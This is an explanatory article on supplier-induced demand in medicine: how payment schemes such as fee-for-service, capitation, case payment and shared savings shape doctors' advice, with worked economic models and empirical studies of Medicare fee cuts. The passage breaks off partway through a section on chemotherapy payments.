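# Supplier-induced demand in medicine and the design of payment schemes

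## What is supplier-induced demand, and how are doctors paid?

In health economics, supplier-induced demand is medical care that patients accept because a doctor has steered them towards it for the doctor's own benefit. For example, an obstetrician attending a woman whose labour has slowed can wait or recommend a caesarean section. The woman has no good way of judging whether the risk to the baby justifies surgery, so she will probably follow the obstetrician's advice. But the obstetrician will also perform the operation and, in many health systems, collect a fee for it, often a larger one than for a vaginal birth. The advice is usually sound, but neither she nor anyone reading her records afterwards can easily tell whether she needed the operation.

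The usual definition comes from McGuire (2000), in *Physician agency*, a survey of how doctors act on their patients' behalf. Johnson (2014), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, reproduces it: a doctor induces demand by influencing what care the patient wants, against the doctor's own interpretation of the patient's best interests. (Both write "physician-induced" for the same thing.)

A doctor can change the amount of care a patient receives without changing the patient's preferences. Because patients cannot resell medical treatment, a doctor can offer a fixed course of it that the patient must accept or refuse as a whole. A doctor can also make further visits more or less attractive by varying the effort put into each one, which no contract can fully specify. McGuire counts these mechanisms as separate from inducement. Both work even if the patient knows as much as the doctor, whereas inducement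 requires a patient who knows less and a doctor who uses that gap to alter her preferences.

The other condition concerns the doctor's own clinical judgement. The test is whether the advice matches what this doctor believes is best for this patient, not whether it matches a guideline or a second opinion. An obstetrician who sincerely but wrongly believes that most slow labours call for surgery gives bad advice but does not induce demand. This makes the concept precise but very hard to study, because hospital records don't show what the doctor privately believed.

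### What does not count

A doctor who convinces a reluctant patient to take blood-pressure tablets has shifted her demand and may earn something from the follow-up visits, but this is honest persuasion. As Johnson notes, part of a doctor's job is to move patients towards the care that serves them, even when that care is profitable.

Differences between doctors are also weak evidence of induced demand. Experience and working conditions change the risks and benefits of a procedure, so a surgeon who performs caesareans every day may reasonably recommend them more often than a colleague who seldom does. Economists call such stable differences practice styles. Two obstetricians can have very different caesarean rates even when both do what they think is best.

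Defensive medicine, meaning tests and procedures that a doctor orders mainly to avoid a lawsuit, is harder to classify. Johnson points out that it fits the wording of the definition, because the doctor is protecting himself at the patient's expense. But the doctor's motive is legal safety rather than a fee, so a new fee schedule would not remove it. The legal motive may even conflict with the financial one. In research that Johnson reviews, malpractice pressure increased the use of diagnostic tests but reduced the use of caesareans, which carry their own legal risks.

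Demand for extra care can also start with the patient. Someone with full insurance pays nothing for an extra scan, so they have little reason to refuse one and may well ask for it. Economists call this moral hazard. The doctor is supposed to act as a check by certifying to the insurer that the treatment is necessary, but Kenneth Arrow pointed out that this check is weak, because doctors may find it convenient, or pleasing to their patients, to prescribe the more expensive option. Full insurance also makes it easier for doctors to induce demand, because a patient who pays nothing has less reason to question a self-serving recommendation.

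### From hospital beds to an economic theory

People suspected that medical supply creates its own demand before the term "supplier-induced demand" existed. In 1959 the American health services researchers Milton Roemer and Max Shain reported that places with more general hospital beds per 1,000 people also used more hospital days per 1,000 people. Roemer then studied what happened when a single hospital added many beds. This work led to Roemer's law, which *Do More Hospital Beds Lead to Higher Hospitalization Rates?* (Delamater, Messina and colleagues, 2013) describes as the claim that hospital beds, once built, tend to be used. The law had a large effect on policy. Many American states adopted certificate-of-need programmes, which require a hospital to demonstrate unmet demand before it expands, and 28 states regulated acute-care beds this way when the paper was written.

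The evidence did not firmly support the policy. Ginsburg (1983), in *Bed availability and hospital utilization*, noted that attempts to measure the effect of bed availability on hospital use had found anything from no effect to a one-to-one relationship. Delamater and colleagues later found a positive association in Michigan, using data on more than a million admissions from 2010.

Even a firm association between supply and use does not establish its cause. In *A Built Bed Is a Filled Bed*, Van Doorslaer and Van Vliet (1989) considered two explanations for the association in the Netherlands, where until 1984 specialists and hospitals generally did better financially by treating people as in-patients. Specialists might have been manipulating demand, or they might have been unsure of the diagnosis and the right treatment and used free beds to be safe. Both explanations predict full beds, and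 Van Doorslaer and Van Vliet chose not to try to separate them. If a doctor admits a borderline patient because a bed is free and sincerely believes this is safer, health-policy writers call it supply-sensitive care. The Incidental Economist's blog post *Supplier-induced demand vs. supply-sensitive care* points out that people often confuse the two. On McGuire's definition, the difference is whether the doctor acts against his own judgement.

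Roemer observed a pattern, and *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (Arrow, 1963), the founding paper of health economics, helps explain why patients are open to this kind of influence. Its central idea here is information asymmetry, where one side of a transaction knows more than the other. What buyers don't know is usually how the product was made. A person buying shoes can tell whether they fit without knowing anything about tanning leather. A patient, however, does not know what the treatment will do for her, which is what she is paying for. Severe illness is also too rare in one life for her to learn from repeated purchases. Nor can she easily work out what better information would be worth to her, since a buyer who knew enough to value it would already have it.

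Arrow argued that because patients know less than doctors, societies rely on trust. They license doctors and expect a doctor's advice about further treatment to be "completely divorced from self-interest", which they don't expect of a salesman's advice. He thought this ethic did constrain doctors, though less absolutely in practice than in theory. He also described an alternative, paying the doctor according to how much the patient benefits. The patient would then not need to worry about knowing less than the doctor, because she would pay only for results. But the doctor would bear the risk that good treatment fails, and Arrow expected that insurers would have to take on some of it.

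The concept is usually credited to Evans (1974), in *Supplier-Induced Demand*. He argued that the information gap lets doctors influence demand directly, without changing the price, and that any model of the market that ignores this is incomplete. In his models, prices could rise as doctors became more plentiful, rather than fall as they would in a textbook market, and patients could end up demanding more of a service when its price went up. From Canadian and American data, he estimated the response of medical output to the number of doctors at around 80 per cent, far above what later studies of surgery found. He concluded that governments could not rely on conventional supply-and-demand reasoning to hold down prices, cure shortages or restrain unnecessary care.

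### What each payment scheme pays for

Doctors are tempted to exploit knowing more than their patients only if they can gain from it. The gain from a service is its margin, which is the payment minus the provider's costs, including time. A self-interested doctor tends to overtreat (provide more care than serves the patient) when the margin is high, and to undertreat (provide too little) when extra care brings in no extra payment.

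Birch (2015), in *Paying for prevention in clinical practice*, sets out the basic arithmetic in a paper on dentists. Total spending on providers is always a product of three numbers:

spending = payment per unit × units per provider × number of providers

Salary pays doctors by the hour of work, fee-for-service by the service, and capitation by the enrolled patient. The hours in a doctor's week and the people in a population are limited, but there is no comparable limit on the number of services. Birch also stresses that the method of payment is separate from the amount, since a doctor can reach any given income under any of the three schemes.

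**Fee-for-service** pays doctors separately for each service they deliver. Birch observes that, in the extreme, a provider could make a whole living from one patient by providing enough services. One advantage of the scheme is that doctors have no financial reason to turn away very ill patients, who will need many services (Rudmik, Wranik and Rudisill-Michaelsen, 2014, *Physician payment methods*).

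**Capitation** reverses this. The provider receives a fixed payment per enrolled patient per period, regardless of how much care it gives, so its income grows with the number of patients and each additional visit is a cost. The danger is "supervised neglect", in which a practice accepts patients and then does too little for them. According to Birch, this is held in check because dissatisfied patients can leave and take their payments with them, which works only while other practices have room on their lists. Capitation also makes healthy patients more profitable than sick ones, so a practice may try to enrol the healthy ("cream-skimming") and refer the sick elsewhere ("dumping"). The standard remedy is risk adjustment, which corrects the payment for how ill the patients were to begin with.

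A **salary** is a fixed payment for working time. It removes the financial incentive to recommend an unnecessary operation, but also the incentive to see one more patient before going home, so employers often write hours and duties into the contract. Salaries suit thinly populated areas, where a doctor could not find enough patients to live on fees or capitation. A **fixed budget** works similarly for institutions. A hospital or group of specialists receives a set sum for the year, which has to cover treatment for whoever comes.

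Insurers often use **case payment** for hospitals, paying a fixed sum per stay. The sum depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of patients whose treatment should cost about the same. Another blood test or night in bed adds cost but no revenue, so the hospital has reason to be economical and perhaps to discharge people too early. It also has reason to admit more patients, since each admission earns a full payment, and to engage in upcoding, which means recording a patient or service in a better-paid category than the facts justify. For example, a hospital that records a minor complication as a major one is paid more for the same care.

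**Bundled payment** extends the single price to a whole episode of care, such as a hip replacement and the recovery from it. The surgeon, the hospital and the rehabilitation clinic share one sum, so they pay for treating a preventable infection themselves. But the price covers only what happens once the episode has begun, so the surgeon has the same financial interest in operating as under fee-for-service, whether or not the patient needs a new hip.

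In a **shared savings** scheme, the insurer sets a spending target for a group of patients, and the provider keeps part of the savings if spending falls below it, usually subject to quality conditions. The provider often still receives a fee for each service. Suppose a practice keeps half of the savings. If it performs a $100 scan, it earns the $100 fee, but the savings fall by $100 and its share falls by $50. If an outside hospital performs the scan, the practice loses the $50 and receives no fee. The practice therefore has less incentive to overprovide its own services and an incentive to limit spending on services from other providers.

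**Pay for performance** ties payment to measured processes or results of care. It is the closest practical equivalent to Arrow's payment by benefit. Birch mentions a physician at the royal court of Siam who earned a fixed fee for each day that the royal family stayed well. Applying this to a whole profession is harder, because health depends on much besides medical care, and doctors can improve their results by choosing patients who were likely to do well anyway. Birch thinks that correcting for this leads back towards the principles of capitation. Partly for these reasons, most programmes reward processes, such as the share of diabetic patients who had their blood pressure checked. Rudmik and colleagues warn that doctors may then neglect care that the programme doesn't measure.

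Few health systems use any of these in pure form. A family doctor might receive capitation for a defined set of services and fees for everything outside it, or a salary plus a percentage of billings. The schemes differ most in what one further service is worth to the provider:

| Scheme | What it pays for | What one more service earns | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | Each service | The fee, minus the cost of providing it | Overtreatment; upcoding of services |
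| Capitation | Each enrolled patient per period | Nothing; it costs time and materials | Undertreatment; selection of healthy patients |
| Salary | Working time | Nothing; it takes effort | Undertreatment |
| Fixed budget | A year's care by an institution | Nothing; it uses up the budget | Undertreatment, often as longer waits |
| Case payment | Each hospital stay, by DRG | Nothing within a stay; a full payment for a new admission | Upcoding; early discharge; needless admissions |
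| Bundled payment | Each episode of care | Nothing within an episode; a full payment for a new one | Selection of low-risk patients; needless episodes |
| Shared savings | Spending below a target, usually on top of fees | The fee, minus the lost share of savings | Undertreatment; selection of cheap patients |
| Pay for performance | Measured processes or results | A bonus if it helps to meet a target | Neglect of unmeasured care; patient selection |

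These predictions are based on the incentives alone. Comparing doctors under different schemes to test them can mislead, because doctors choose where to work and patients choose their doctors. Researchers therefore prefer to study payment reforms, often with a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in, say, the caesarean rate among doctors whose pay the reform altered and subtract the change over the same period among doctors whose pay stayed the same. If the rate rises by four percentage points in the first group and one point in the second, the estimated effect is three points. The estimate is sound only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the reform.

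That condition can be hard to check. In 1976 Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, lowered its fees in Denver and raised them in the surrounding areas. The economist Thomas Rice compared how the volume of care changed in each. Johnson cautions that Rice's data covered too short a period to establish whether the city and its surroundings were already following different trends.

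## Why would a change in pay change medical advice?

When Medicare lowered its fees in Denver in 1976, economists had good reason to expect either more care or less. Each service now earned doctors less, which gave them less reason to provide it. But their incomes also fell, and they could make up the loss by providing more services. In McGuire and Pauly's (1991) model, either effect can be the larger one, depending on how strongly doctors feel the loss of income.

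### Income against discomfort

In the model that Hirth and Chernew (1999) restate in *The Physician Labor Market in a Managed Care-Dominated Environment*, the doctor likes income and leisure and dislikes inducing demand. They treat this dislike as the psychological discomfort of letting the patient down. Insurers set the fees, so the doctor can raise his income only by providing more services. He can get patients to accept more by pressing them harder.

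He goes on inducing for as long as the extra income is worth more to him than the discomfort. If the margin already allows for his time, he stops where

margin × value to him of an extra dollar = discomfort of inducing one more service

A fee cut changes the doctor's gain from inducing demand in two ways. The margin falls, which makes the service less worth inducing and tends to shift him towards services that still pay well (the substitution effect). His income also falls, so an extra dollar matters more to him and he will put up with more discomfort to earn it (the income effect).

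Suppose a doctor provides 100 services a month for $100 each, and each costs him $50 to provide. His margin is $50 per service, so he earns $5,000 a month. If the insurer cuts the fee to $90, his margin falls by a fifth, to $40, and the same work earns him $4,000. If an extra dollar is worth no more to him than before, he will induce less. If an extra dollar becomes 25 per cent more valuable to him, the two effects cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and volume stays the same. If its value rises by more than that, he will induce more. Suppose halving his income would make an extra dollar four times as valuable, and each induced service causes him the same discomfort. He will then provide about 112 services and earn about $4,470, recovering nearly half of the lost income.

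It also matters how much of his income the service brings in. If his other income stays the same, a small fee cut raises volume only when

(% rise in the value of a dollar when income falls by 1%) × (share of income from the service) > 1

In the example, the first number is about 2 and the share is 1, so volume rises. If the service brought in only a fifth of the doctor's income, the product of the two would be 0.4 and he would provide less of it. Johnson considers Medicare a useful payer to study because its patients make up a large part of many practices, so a change in its fees can noticeably change a doctor's income.

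The prediction is firmer for services whose fees the insurer did not cut. If Medicare cuts a fee, a doctor who also treats privately insured patients earns the same margin on them as before, but he is poorer, so that margin is worth more to him. Only the extra discomfort of inducing more demand among his Medicare patients could hold him back. But if he needs money badly enough to press Medicare patients harder for a smaller margin, he has even more reason to press the private patients. The volume of these services should therefore grow, whatever happens to the service whose fee fell. Rice, Stearns and colleagues (1999) made a similar prediction about Medicare's cuts to surgical fees in the late 1980s, which made privately insured patients relatively more lucrative. Tai-Seale, Rice and Stearns (1998), in *Volume responses to medicare payment reductions with multiple payers*, tested the model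 on discharges from about 200 American hospitals.

McGuire and Pauly assumed that a doctor keeps the same number of patients however hard he presses them to accept more services. Hirth and Chernew assumed instead that patients leave a doctor they find too aggressive, so beyond a certain point pressing harder reduces the total number of services he sells. A doctor who dislikes inducing demand stops before that point, because close to it the extra pressure brings in almost no money. Hirth and Chernew used this to explain why doctors' incomes hardly suffered for years while managed care insurance plans, which monitor doctors and restrict which ones their members can see, drew patients away from fee-for-service practices. On their account, doctors could at first make up for lost patients by treating the remaining ones more intensively, but not indefinitely.

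### Do doctors aim for a target income?

In one of the McGuire–Pauly model's two limiting cases, a dollar is worth the same to the doctor however much he earns, so there is no income effect and he maximises profit, net of his time and discomfort. A fee cut then always reduces volume. He may already have been inducing demand, but the cut does not lead him to induce more.

The other case is the target-income hypothesis, which holds that doctors aim for a particular income, such as what they earned in the past or what other professionals earn, and induce as much demand as they need to reach it. To get back to $5,000 a month on a margin of $40, the doctor in the example would have to provide 125 services. The insurer, which used to pay him $10,000 a month, would now pay 125 × $90 = $11,250. The fee cut would raise spending because the doctor has to cover the costs of the extra services as well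 as replace his lost income. With the milder income effect and 112 services, spending would hardly change.

The main objection to the target-income hypothesis is that it needs an odd set of preferences. An extra dollar has to be worth a great deal to the doctor just below the target and almost nothing just above it. A doctor with a target of $5,000 a month would recommend 25 more services to get there from $4,000, but not one more to earn another $40. Hirth and Chernew note that economists can reconcile this with ordinary utility maximisation only by making several strong assumptions. The hypothesis is also hard to test unless someone measures the target separately, because an economist could otherwise call any income the target after the fact.

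Rizzo and Blumenthal (1996) measured doctors' target incomes in *Is the target income hypothesis an economic heresy?* Among self-employed primary care doctors on fee-for-service, a 10 per cent higher ratio of target to actual income was associated with prices about 3 per cent higher. They found no such increase among self-employed doctors whom insurers paid in other ways. But raising prices is not inducement, and an ordinary income effect could also lead doctors who feel poor to charge more. Targets also change with income. *Physician income targets*, a study of American doctors under 40 in 1987, found that when a self-employed doctor's income fell by 10 per cent, the target fell by 3 per cent. A doctor whose income dropped from a target of $200,000 to $180,000 would then aim for about $194,000. This is compatible with doctors having income goals, but it gives little reason to prefer a sharp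 target to the intermediate case, in which they recover part of what they lose.

### Weighing the patient's benefit against profit

In the McGuire–Pauly model, a doctor limits how much demand he induces because he dislikes doing it. *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement* (Ellis and McGuire, 1986) instead assumes that he cares how much treatment benefits the patient, so its model can explain undertreatment as well as overtreatment. Writing shortly after Medicare began paying hospitals a fixed sum per stay in 1983, Ellis and McGuire wanted to know whether doctors would now provide too little care.

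In their model, the doctor chooses the quantity of care, q, and a fully insured patient accepts it. He tries to make the following as large as possible:

α × B(q) + profit

B(q) is the dollar value of the care to the patient, and α is the weight the doctor gives to a dollar of the patient's benefit compared with a dollar of profit. He ignores the patient's benefit if α is 0 and weighs it equally with profit if α is 1, in which case Ellis and McGuire call him a "perfect agent". The doctor in their model weighs the profit of the hospital where he works, but the same algebra applies to a practice that receives capitation and keeps what it doesn't spend.

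Suppose that one more unit of care is worth 100 − 10q dollars to the patient. The value of another unit starts at $100, falls to $50 after five units and reaches zero after ten. Beyond that, more care harms her, for instance because a longer stay in hospital exposes her to infection. Each unit costs $20 to provide. The efficient quantity is the one at which the last unit is worth exactly what it costs:

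100 − 10q = 20, so q = 8

A doctor with α = 0.5 adds units until half of the patient's gain from one more equals what that unit costs him. Under capitation, he bears the full $20 cost of each unit. If the insurer repays half of his costs on top of a smaller capitation payment, he bears $10. If it repays all of them, he bears nothing, and if it pays a fee of $30 per unit, he gains $10 on each.

| Payment | The doctor stops where | Units | Patient's benefit | Cost of care | Benefit minus cost |
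|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitation | 0.5 × (100 − 10q) = 20 | 6 | $420 | $120 | $300 |
| Capitation plus half of costs | 0.5 × (100 − 10q) = 10 | 8 | $480 | $160 | $320 |
| Exact repayment of costs | 0.5 × (100 − 10q) = 0 | 10 | $500 | $200 | $300 |
| Fee of $10 above cost | 0.5 × (100 − 10q) = −10 | 12 | $480 | $240 | $240 |

Under the $30 fee, the patient ends up no better off than with eight units, although her care costs $80 more. Only part of the extra care is induced demand. A well-informed patient with full insurance would accept more care until it stopped helping her, at ten units. The units between eight and ten are moral hazard, because they help her but by less than they cost. The units between ten and twelve require inducement, because an informed patient would refuse them.

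This assumes she can stop when she likes. If the doctor offered her a fixed course of twelve units or nothing, she would accept it even with full information, since $480 of benefit is better than none. McGuire distinguishes this kind of take-it-or-leave-it offer from inducement.

### How much of the cost should the insurer repay?

Half is the right share to repay in the example because α is 0.5. If the insurer repays a share r of the cost per unit, c, the doctor bears (1 − r)c and stops where

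α × B′(q) = (1 − r) × c

where B′(q) is the value of one more unit to the patient. Efficiency requires B′(q) = c. Putting that into the equation gives α = 1 − r, or

r = 1 − α

The insurer should repay a larger share of costs when the doctor gives less weight to the patient's benefit. A perfect agent, who weighs the patient's benefit fully against the cost, needs no repayment. The same share works for patients who need a lot of care and patients who need little, as long as the doctor gives them equal weight, because the rule doesn't depend on how much a patient benefits from care.

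Mixed payment also reduces the incentive to choose patients by cost. Suppose a hospital expects the average stay to cost $160. If the insurer pays a flat $160, the hospital gains $120 on a patient who costs $40 and loses $140 on one who costs $300. If the insurer pays $80 plus half of the costs, the hospital gains $60 on the first patient and loses $70 on the second. It then has less reason to admit people who hardly need care or to avoid those who need a great deal. It also gains less from upcoding because the fixed sum is smaller.

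Insurers, however, don't know α. If an insurer repays half of every doctor's costs in the example, a doctor with α = 0.25 will provide six units and one with α = 1 will provide nine. Raising the share to three-quarters would bring the less caring doctor up to eight units, but it would also bring the perfect agent up to nine and a half.

*Custom-made health-care* (Keser, Montmarquette and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how much doctors might differ. Keser and colleagues asked 23 students in health disciplines to choose how much care to give virtual patients, some under fees and some under capitation. The students kept the profits, and the patients' benefits became donations to medical charities. On average, patients under fees received more than twice as many services as those under capitation. In the first half of the experiment, the researchers classed eleven students as profit maximisers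 and only two as maximisers of patient benefit, and most of the others showed mixed motives. They then cut the capitation payment by 20 per cent, and the students didn't change how they treated either group. A constant α predicts this, because a lump sum does not appear in the condition for where to stop. But the students earned only about 18 Canadian dollars on average, so a cut of this size could hardly have made them feel poorer.

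Ellis and McGuire suggested estimating α by comparing how strongly patients and doctors respond to money. In the example, an informed patient paying for her own care would want one unit less for each $10 rise in the price. A doctor with α = 0.5 provides two more units for each $10 rise in the insurer's payment per unit. Dividing the patient's one unit by the doctor's two gives 0.5, the value of α. But this works only if patients' actual demand reflects the true benefit of care. If doctors influence that demand, the estimate is unreliable, and those are the cases where an insurer most needs it.

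The payment scheme may also change α, the weight doctors give to patients' benefit relative to the hospital's profit. Ellis and McGuire expected hospitals with fixed payments to compete for doctors who use few hospital services and give more weight to profit. An insurer that measured α before a reform might then reimburse too little of the hospital's costs afterwards.

### Equal margins

An insurer doesn't need to know α if it can make the doctor's profit the same whatever he recommends. This idea comes from research on credence goods, which are goods and services where the seller knows better than the buyer which quality the buyer needs. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) analysed a market in which each customer has either a minor or a major problem. A cheap treatment fixes only the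 minor problem, while an expensive one fixes both. A customer whose problem goes away after the expensive treatment never learns whether the cheap one would have been enough.

Suppose the cheap treatment costs the expert $100 and the expensive one $400. At prices of $150 and $500, the margins are $50 and $100, so a self-interested expert sells everyone the expensive treatment. At $150 and $430, the margin on the expensive treatment is only $30, so he sells everyone the cheap one, even those it won't help. At $150 and $450, he earns $50 either way and has no financial reason to misadvise anyone. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that he then gives the right treatment, and slight guilt about giving the wrong one would be enough to make him do so.

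Their result depends on several conditions. Customers must be alike in their risks and in how much they value a cure, and they must accept treatment from the expert who diagnosed them. They must also be able to verify which treatment they received, or the expert could charge for the expensive one while providing the cheap one. Patients can usually verify surgery. A woman knows, for example, whether she has had a caesarean. If the law also reliably prevents undertreatment, the margin on the expensive treatment can be equal to or lower than the margin on the cheap one.

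In the market Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe, customers see the prices and work out what each expert will be tempted to recommend, so experts do best by setting the same margin on every treatment. But patients with full insurance have little reason to study a doctor's fees, and insurers or governments often set them. Whoever sets the fees therefore has to equalise the margins, which requires knowing what each treatment costs the doctor.

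The largest of these costs may be time. Suppose an obstetrician receives $1,500 for any birth, and a caesarean takes two hours of her time while a vaginal birth takes eight. If she could earn $100 an hour from other patients, she is left with $1,300 for the caesarean and $700 for the vaginal birth after subtracting that lost income. Equal fees still favour surgery, and the fee for a vaginal birth would have to be $600 higher to make the margins equal. But if she has no other patients waiting, she loses no income from the extra hours, and equal fees give equal margins. A fee schedule that works when a maternity ward is quiet can therefore distort advice when it is busy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer draw the same conclusion from a model by the economist Winand Emons, in which the treatment that takes up more of an expert's capacity needs a higher price when capacity is scarce but not when it is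 idle.

Even with equal margins, a doctor has a reason to treat healthy people if either treatment earns him $50 and sending the patient home earns nothing. A doctor whose profit does not depend on his advice also has no reason to economise. In the earlier example, repaying costs exactly makes the margin zero on every unit. Any doctor with α above zero then provides ten units, which is best for the patient but two more than the efficient quantity.

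### Inducement or ordinary profit-seeking?

A doctor with fully informed patients may also respond to fees, by making take-it-or-leave-it offers or varying his effort. So when a fee cut shifts care from one service to another, it shows that money matters to the doctor, but not that he has misled anyone. Johnson compares the predictions for three kinds of doctor:

| Observation | Perfect agent | Profit-seeker with informed patients | Doctor who induces demand |
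|---|---|---|---|
| Care shifts towards services whose relative fees have risen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patients receive a different amount of care from what is best for them | No | Possible | Yes |
| Volume rises when the doctor's income falls but margins stay the same | No | No | Yes, if there is an income effect |
| Better-informed patients receive less care under fee-for-service | No | No | Yes |

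Only the last two rows distinguish inducement from ordinary profit-seeking. A profit-seeker already provides the most profitable amount of care, and losing income for an unrelated reason doesn't change that amount. A doctor who induces demand holds back because he finds inducing unpleasant, and he may hold back less when he needs the money. Comparing patients by how much they know works because knowledgeable patients are harder to mislead. A profit-seeker whose patients all know what they need has no such reason to treat some of them differently.

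These predictions are more useful for confirming inducement than for ruling it out. Johnson points out that a study of income shocks tests both whether doctors induce demand and whether they induce more when they become poorer. The doctor in the worked example who provides twelve units for a $30 fee would still provide twelve after losing half his savings, because his α is constant and he has no income effect. A study of income shocks would find no response from him, even though two of his twelve units are induced.

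## How can self-serving advice be detected in medical data?

Medical records don't show what a doctor believed was best, so economists look for patterns of care that honest advice would not produce. The oldest studies compare places with many doctors with places that have few. Later studies follow doctors through a change in their fees, or compare patients who know a lot about medicine with those who know little.

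### Do more surgeons lead to more surgery?

If more surgeons settle in a town whose population stays the same, each has fewer patients and earns less. Surgeons who induce demand may then recommend operations to more of their remaining patients. A researcher who can't observe surgeons' incomes can therefore check whether surgery rates rise with the number of surgeons per head.

Surgeons also move to areas where more surgery is needed. A town full of retired people has more hip fractures and attracts more surgeons, even if all of them are honest. The American economist Victor Fuchs (1978) tried to account for this using two-stage least squares. He first predicted the number of surgeons in each area from features that should make it a pleasant place for a surgeon to live without increasing its residents' need for surgery, including hotel receipts, the share of white residents and whether the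 area was metropolitan. He then compared surgery rates with the predicted number of surgeons instead of the actual number. According to Johnson, he found that 10 per cent more surgeons meant 3 per cent more surgery, and he interpreted this as induced demand.

Even on this estimate, the additional surgeons did not create enough work to keep everyone as busy as before. If 10 per cent more surgeons share 3 per cent more operations, each performs about 6 per cent fewer. Later estimates were smaller. Cromwell and Mitchell (1986), who used more data and smaller areas, found 1.3 per cent more elective surgery for the same rise in surgeons, and Rossiter and Wilensky found still weaker effects using data on individual doctors.

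The method works only if hotel receipts and the other measures are related to the demand for surgery solely through the surgeons they attract. Gruber and Owings, who studied caesareans, suspected that places attractive to doctors also differed in how much of the bill patients paid themselves. More surgeons can also mean shorter journeys and waits, or lower prices. Someone who has put up with a hernia because the nearest surgeon was two hours away may have it repaired when one opens a practice nearby, which raises the surgery rate without anyone having misled her.

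Dranove and Wehner (1994), in *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, tested the method on the number of births. An obstetrician may influence how a baby is delivered, but has almost no influence on whether a woman becomes pregnant. The results nevertheless implied that more obstetricians led to more births.

Dranove and Wehner traced this result to at least two faults. The variables in the first stage did not isolate differences in the supply of obstetricians, and the second stage did not deal properly with patients who cross borders. Suppose two neighbouring counties each have 1,000 expectant mothers, but only one has a large maternity hospital. If 300 women travel there to give birth, that county records 1,300 births and the other 700. The county with more obstetricians has more births, although the obstetricians did not cause the extra births. The same can happen with surgery, because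 people also travel to cities for operations.

Fuchs's surgeons may still have induced demand, but his 3 per cent is poor evidence of it if the method also finds an effect where there can be almost none. A better test needs a loss of income unrelated to where doctors choose to live, and Medicare has repeatedly caused such losses by changing its fees.

### What do doctors do when their fees fall?

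Rice (1983) studied Medicare's 1976 fee change in Colorado using all Medicare claims from the state's doctors between 1976 and 1978. Doctors who were worse off under the new fees provided more intensive medical and surgical services, performed more surgery and ordered more laboratory tests. According to Johnson, a 10 per cent fee cut led to 6.1 per cent more medical services and 2.7 per cent more surgery.

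Patients' costs may have changed as well. In an earlier paper, Rice and McCall found that the doctors who lost out became less willing to accept "assignment", which means treating Medicare's payment as payment in full. Without assignment, they could bill patients for the difference. Johnson cautions that these changes in cost may have affected how much care patients wanted.

A 1989 law cut Medicare's fees for procedures that Congress considered overpriced. *Physician Behavioral-Response to a Medicare Price Reduction* (Nguyen and Derrick, 1997) compared individual practices in 1989 and 1990. Practices that faced significant cuts increased their volume enough to recoup about 40 cents of each dollar they would have lost. The others did not change their behaviour. Johnson adds that the response was statistically significant only for the 20 per cent of doctors with the largest cuts.

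Winnie Yip (1998) studied 232 chest surgeons in New York and Washington states whose coronary bypass fees Medicare had cut under a 1987 law. (Johnson's review links her study to the later cuts, but her data are from 1987 and 1989.) The surgeons recouped about 70 per cent of the income they would have lost, according to a federal research summary, *Doctors sometimes compensate for Medicare fee cuts by increasing volume*. They performed more bypasses, and more of the costlier operations that bypass four vessels instead of three.

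To see what recouping 70 per cent involves, take a surgeon who performs 100 operations at $1,000 each, and ignore his costs. If the insurer cuts the fee by 20 per cent, to $800, the same work brings in $80,000 instead of $100,000. To recoup 70 per cent of the missing $20,000, he needs another $14,000. At $800 each, that takes 17.5 more operations. In general,

% more operations = share recouped × fee cut ÷ (1 − fee cut)

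which here is 0.7 × 20% ÷ 0.8 = 17.5%. The insurer now pays $94,000, so it saves $6,000 and not the $20,000 it might have expected.

| Share of lost revenue recouped | More operations per 100 | Insurer's saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $20,000 |
| 40% (Nguyen and Derrick's estimate) | 10 | $12,000 |
| 50% (Medicare's planning assumption) | 12.5 | $10,000 |
| 70% (Yip's estimate) | 17.5 | $6,000 |
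| All | 25 | $0 |

The agency that ran Medicare assumed that doctors would recoup half of what they lost from a fee cut. On that assumption, a 20 per cent cut would raise volume by 12.5 per cent, which is also the figure in Healthcare Economist's *Cutting Medicare Reimbursement Increases the Quantity of Medical Care* (2008). By the same formula, Rice's figures imply that Colorado doctors recouped about 55 per cent of their losses on medical services and 24 per cent on surgery.

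The table's operation counts are simplified. Yip's surgeons recouped some of their income through more complex operations and through private patients, whose fees Medicare had not cut, so they didn't need 17.5 per cent more Medicare bypasses for each 20 per cent cut. A surgeon's costs, however, increase the number of extra operations he needs. If each operation costs him $300, the fee cut reduces his margin from $700 to $500, and he needs 28 more operations to recoup $14,000.

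Yip's study is unusually informative because it includes private patients. The surgeons who lost the most income from the Medicare fee cut did more bypasses on both Medicare and private patients. Surgeons responding only to profit margins would have done fewer on Medicare patients and more on private ones. Lower prices cannot explain the increase among private patients, since the cut did not apply to them. The increase in both groups matches the McGuire–Pauly model's prediction for a doctor with a strong income effect.

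Healthcare Economist's *Effect of Decreasing Medicare Reimbursement Rates on CABG Surgeries* (2010) quotes Yip's figures, in which bypasses made up 41 per cent of the surgeons' practice volume and Medicare paid for 51 per cent of those bypasses. Medicare bypasses were therefore about a fifth of the surgeons' work. If they were also a fifth of income, the rule from the previous section implies that an extra dollar must become almost 5 per cent more valuable to a surgeon for each 1 per cent of income he loses. That is a much stronger income effect than in that section's worked example, where the figure was 2. But Medicare considered bypasses overpriced, so their share of income was probably larger than their share of volume, and a weaker income effect would then be enough.

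The same blog post cautions that the data come from only two states and that Yip did not measure what happened to other treatments for the same heart disease. The rise in three- and four-vessel operations may also be partly upcoding, which cheats the insurer but does not change the patient's care.

### More chemotherapy, but different drugs

American oncologists buy many cancer drugs themselves, give them to patients in their offices and bill the insurer. In 2004 Medicare paid them an average of $1.22 for every dollar the drugs cost. From January 2005, a new formula set the payment at 6 per cent above each drug's average sales price. Mireille Jacobson and colleagues studied the effect on more than 222,000 Medicare patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer. *Expect the Unexpected?* (Jacobson and Newhouse, 2010), an essay for the health-policy foundation NIHCM, describes the results.

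The share of patients who received chemotherapy within a month of diagnosis rose from 16.5 per cent before the cut to 18.9 per cent afterwards, or about one more patient in every 42. Almost all of the increase was in doctors' offices, where the oncologists earned the margin on the drugs.

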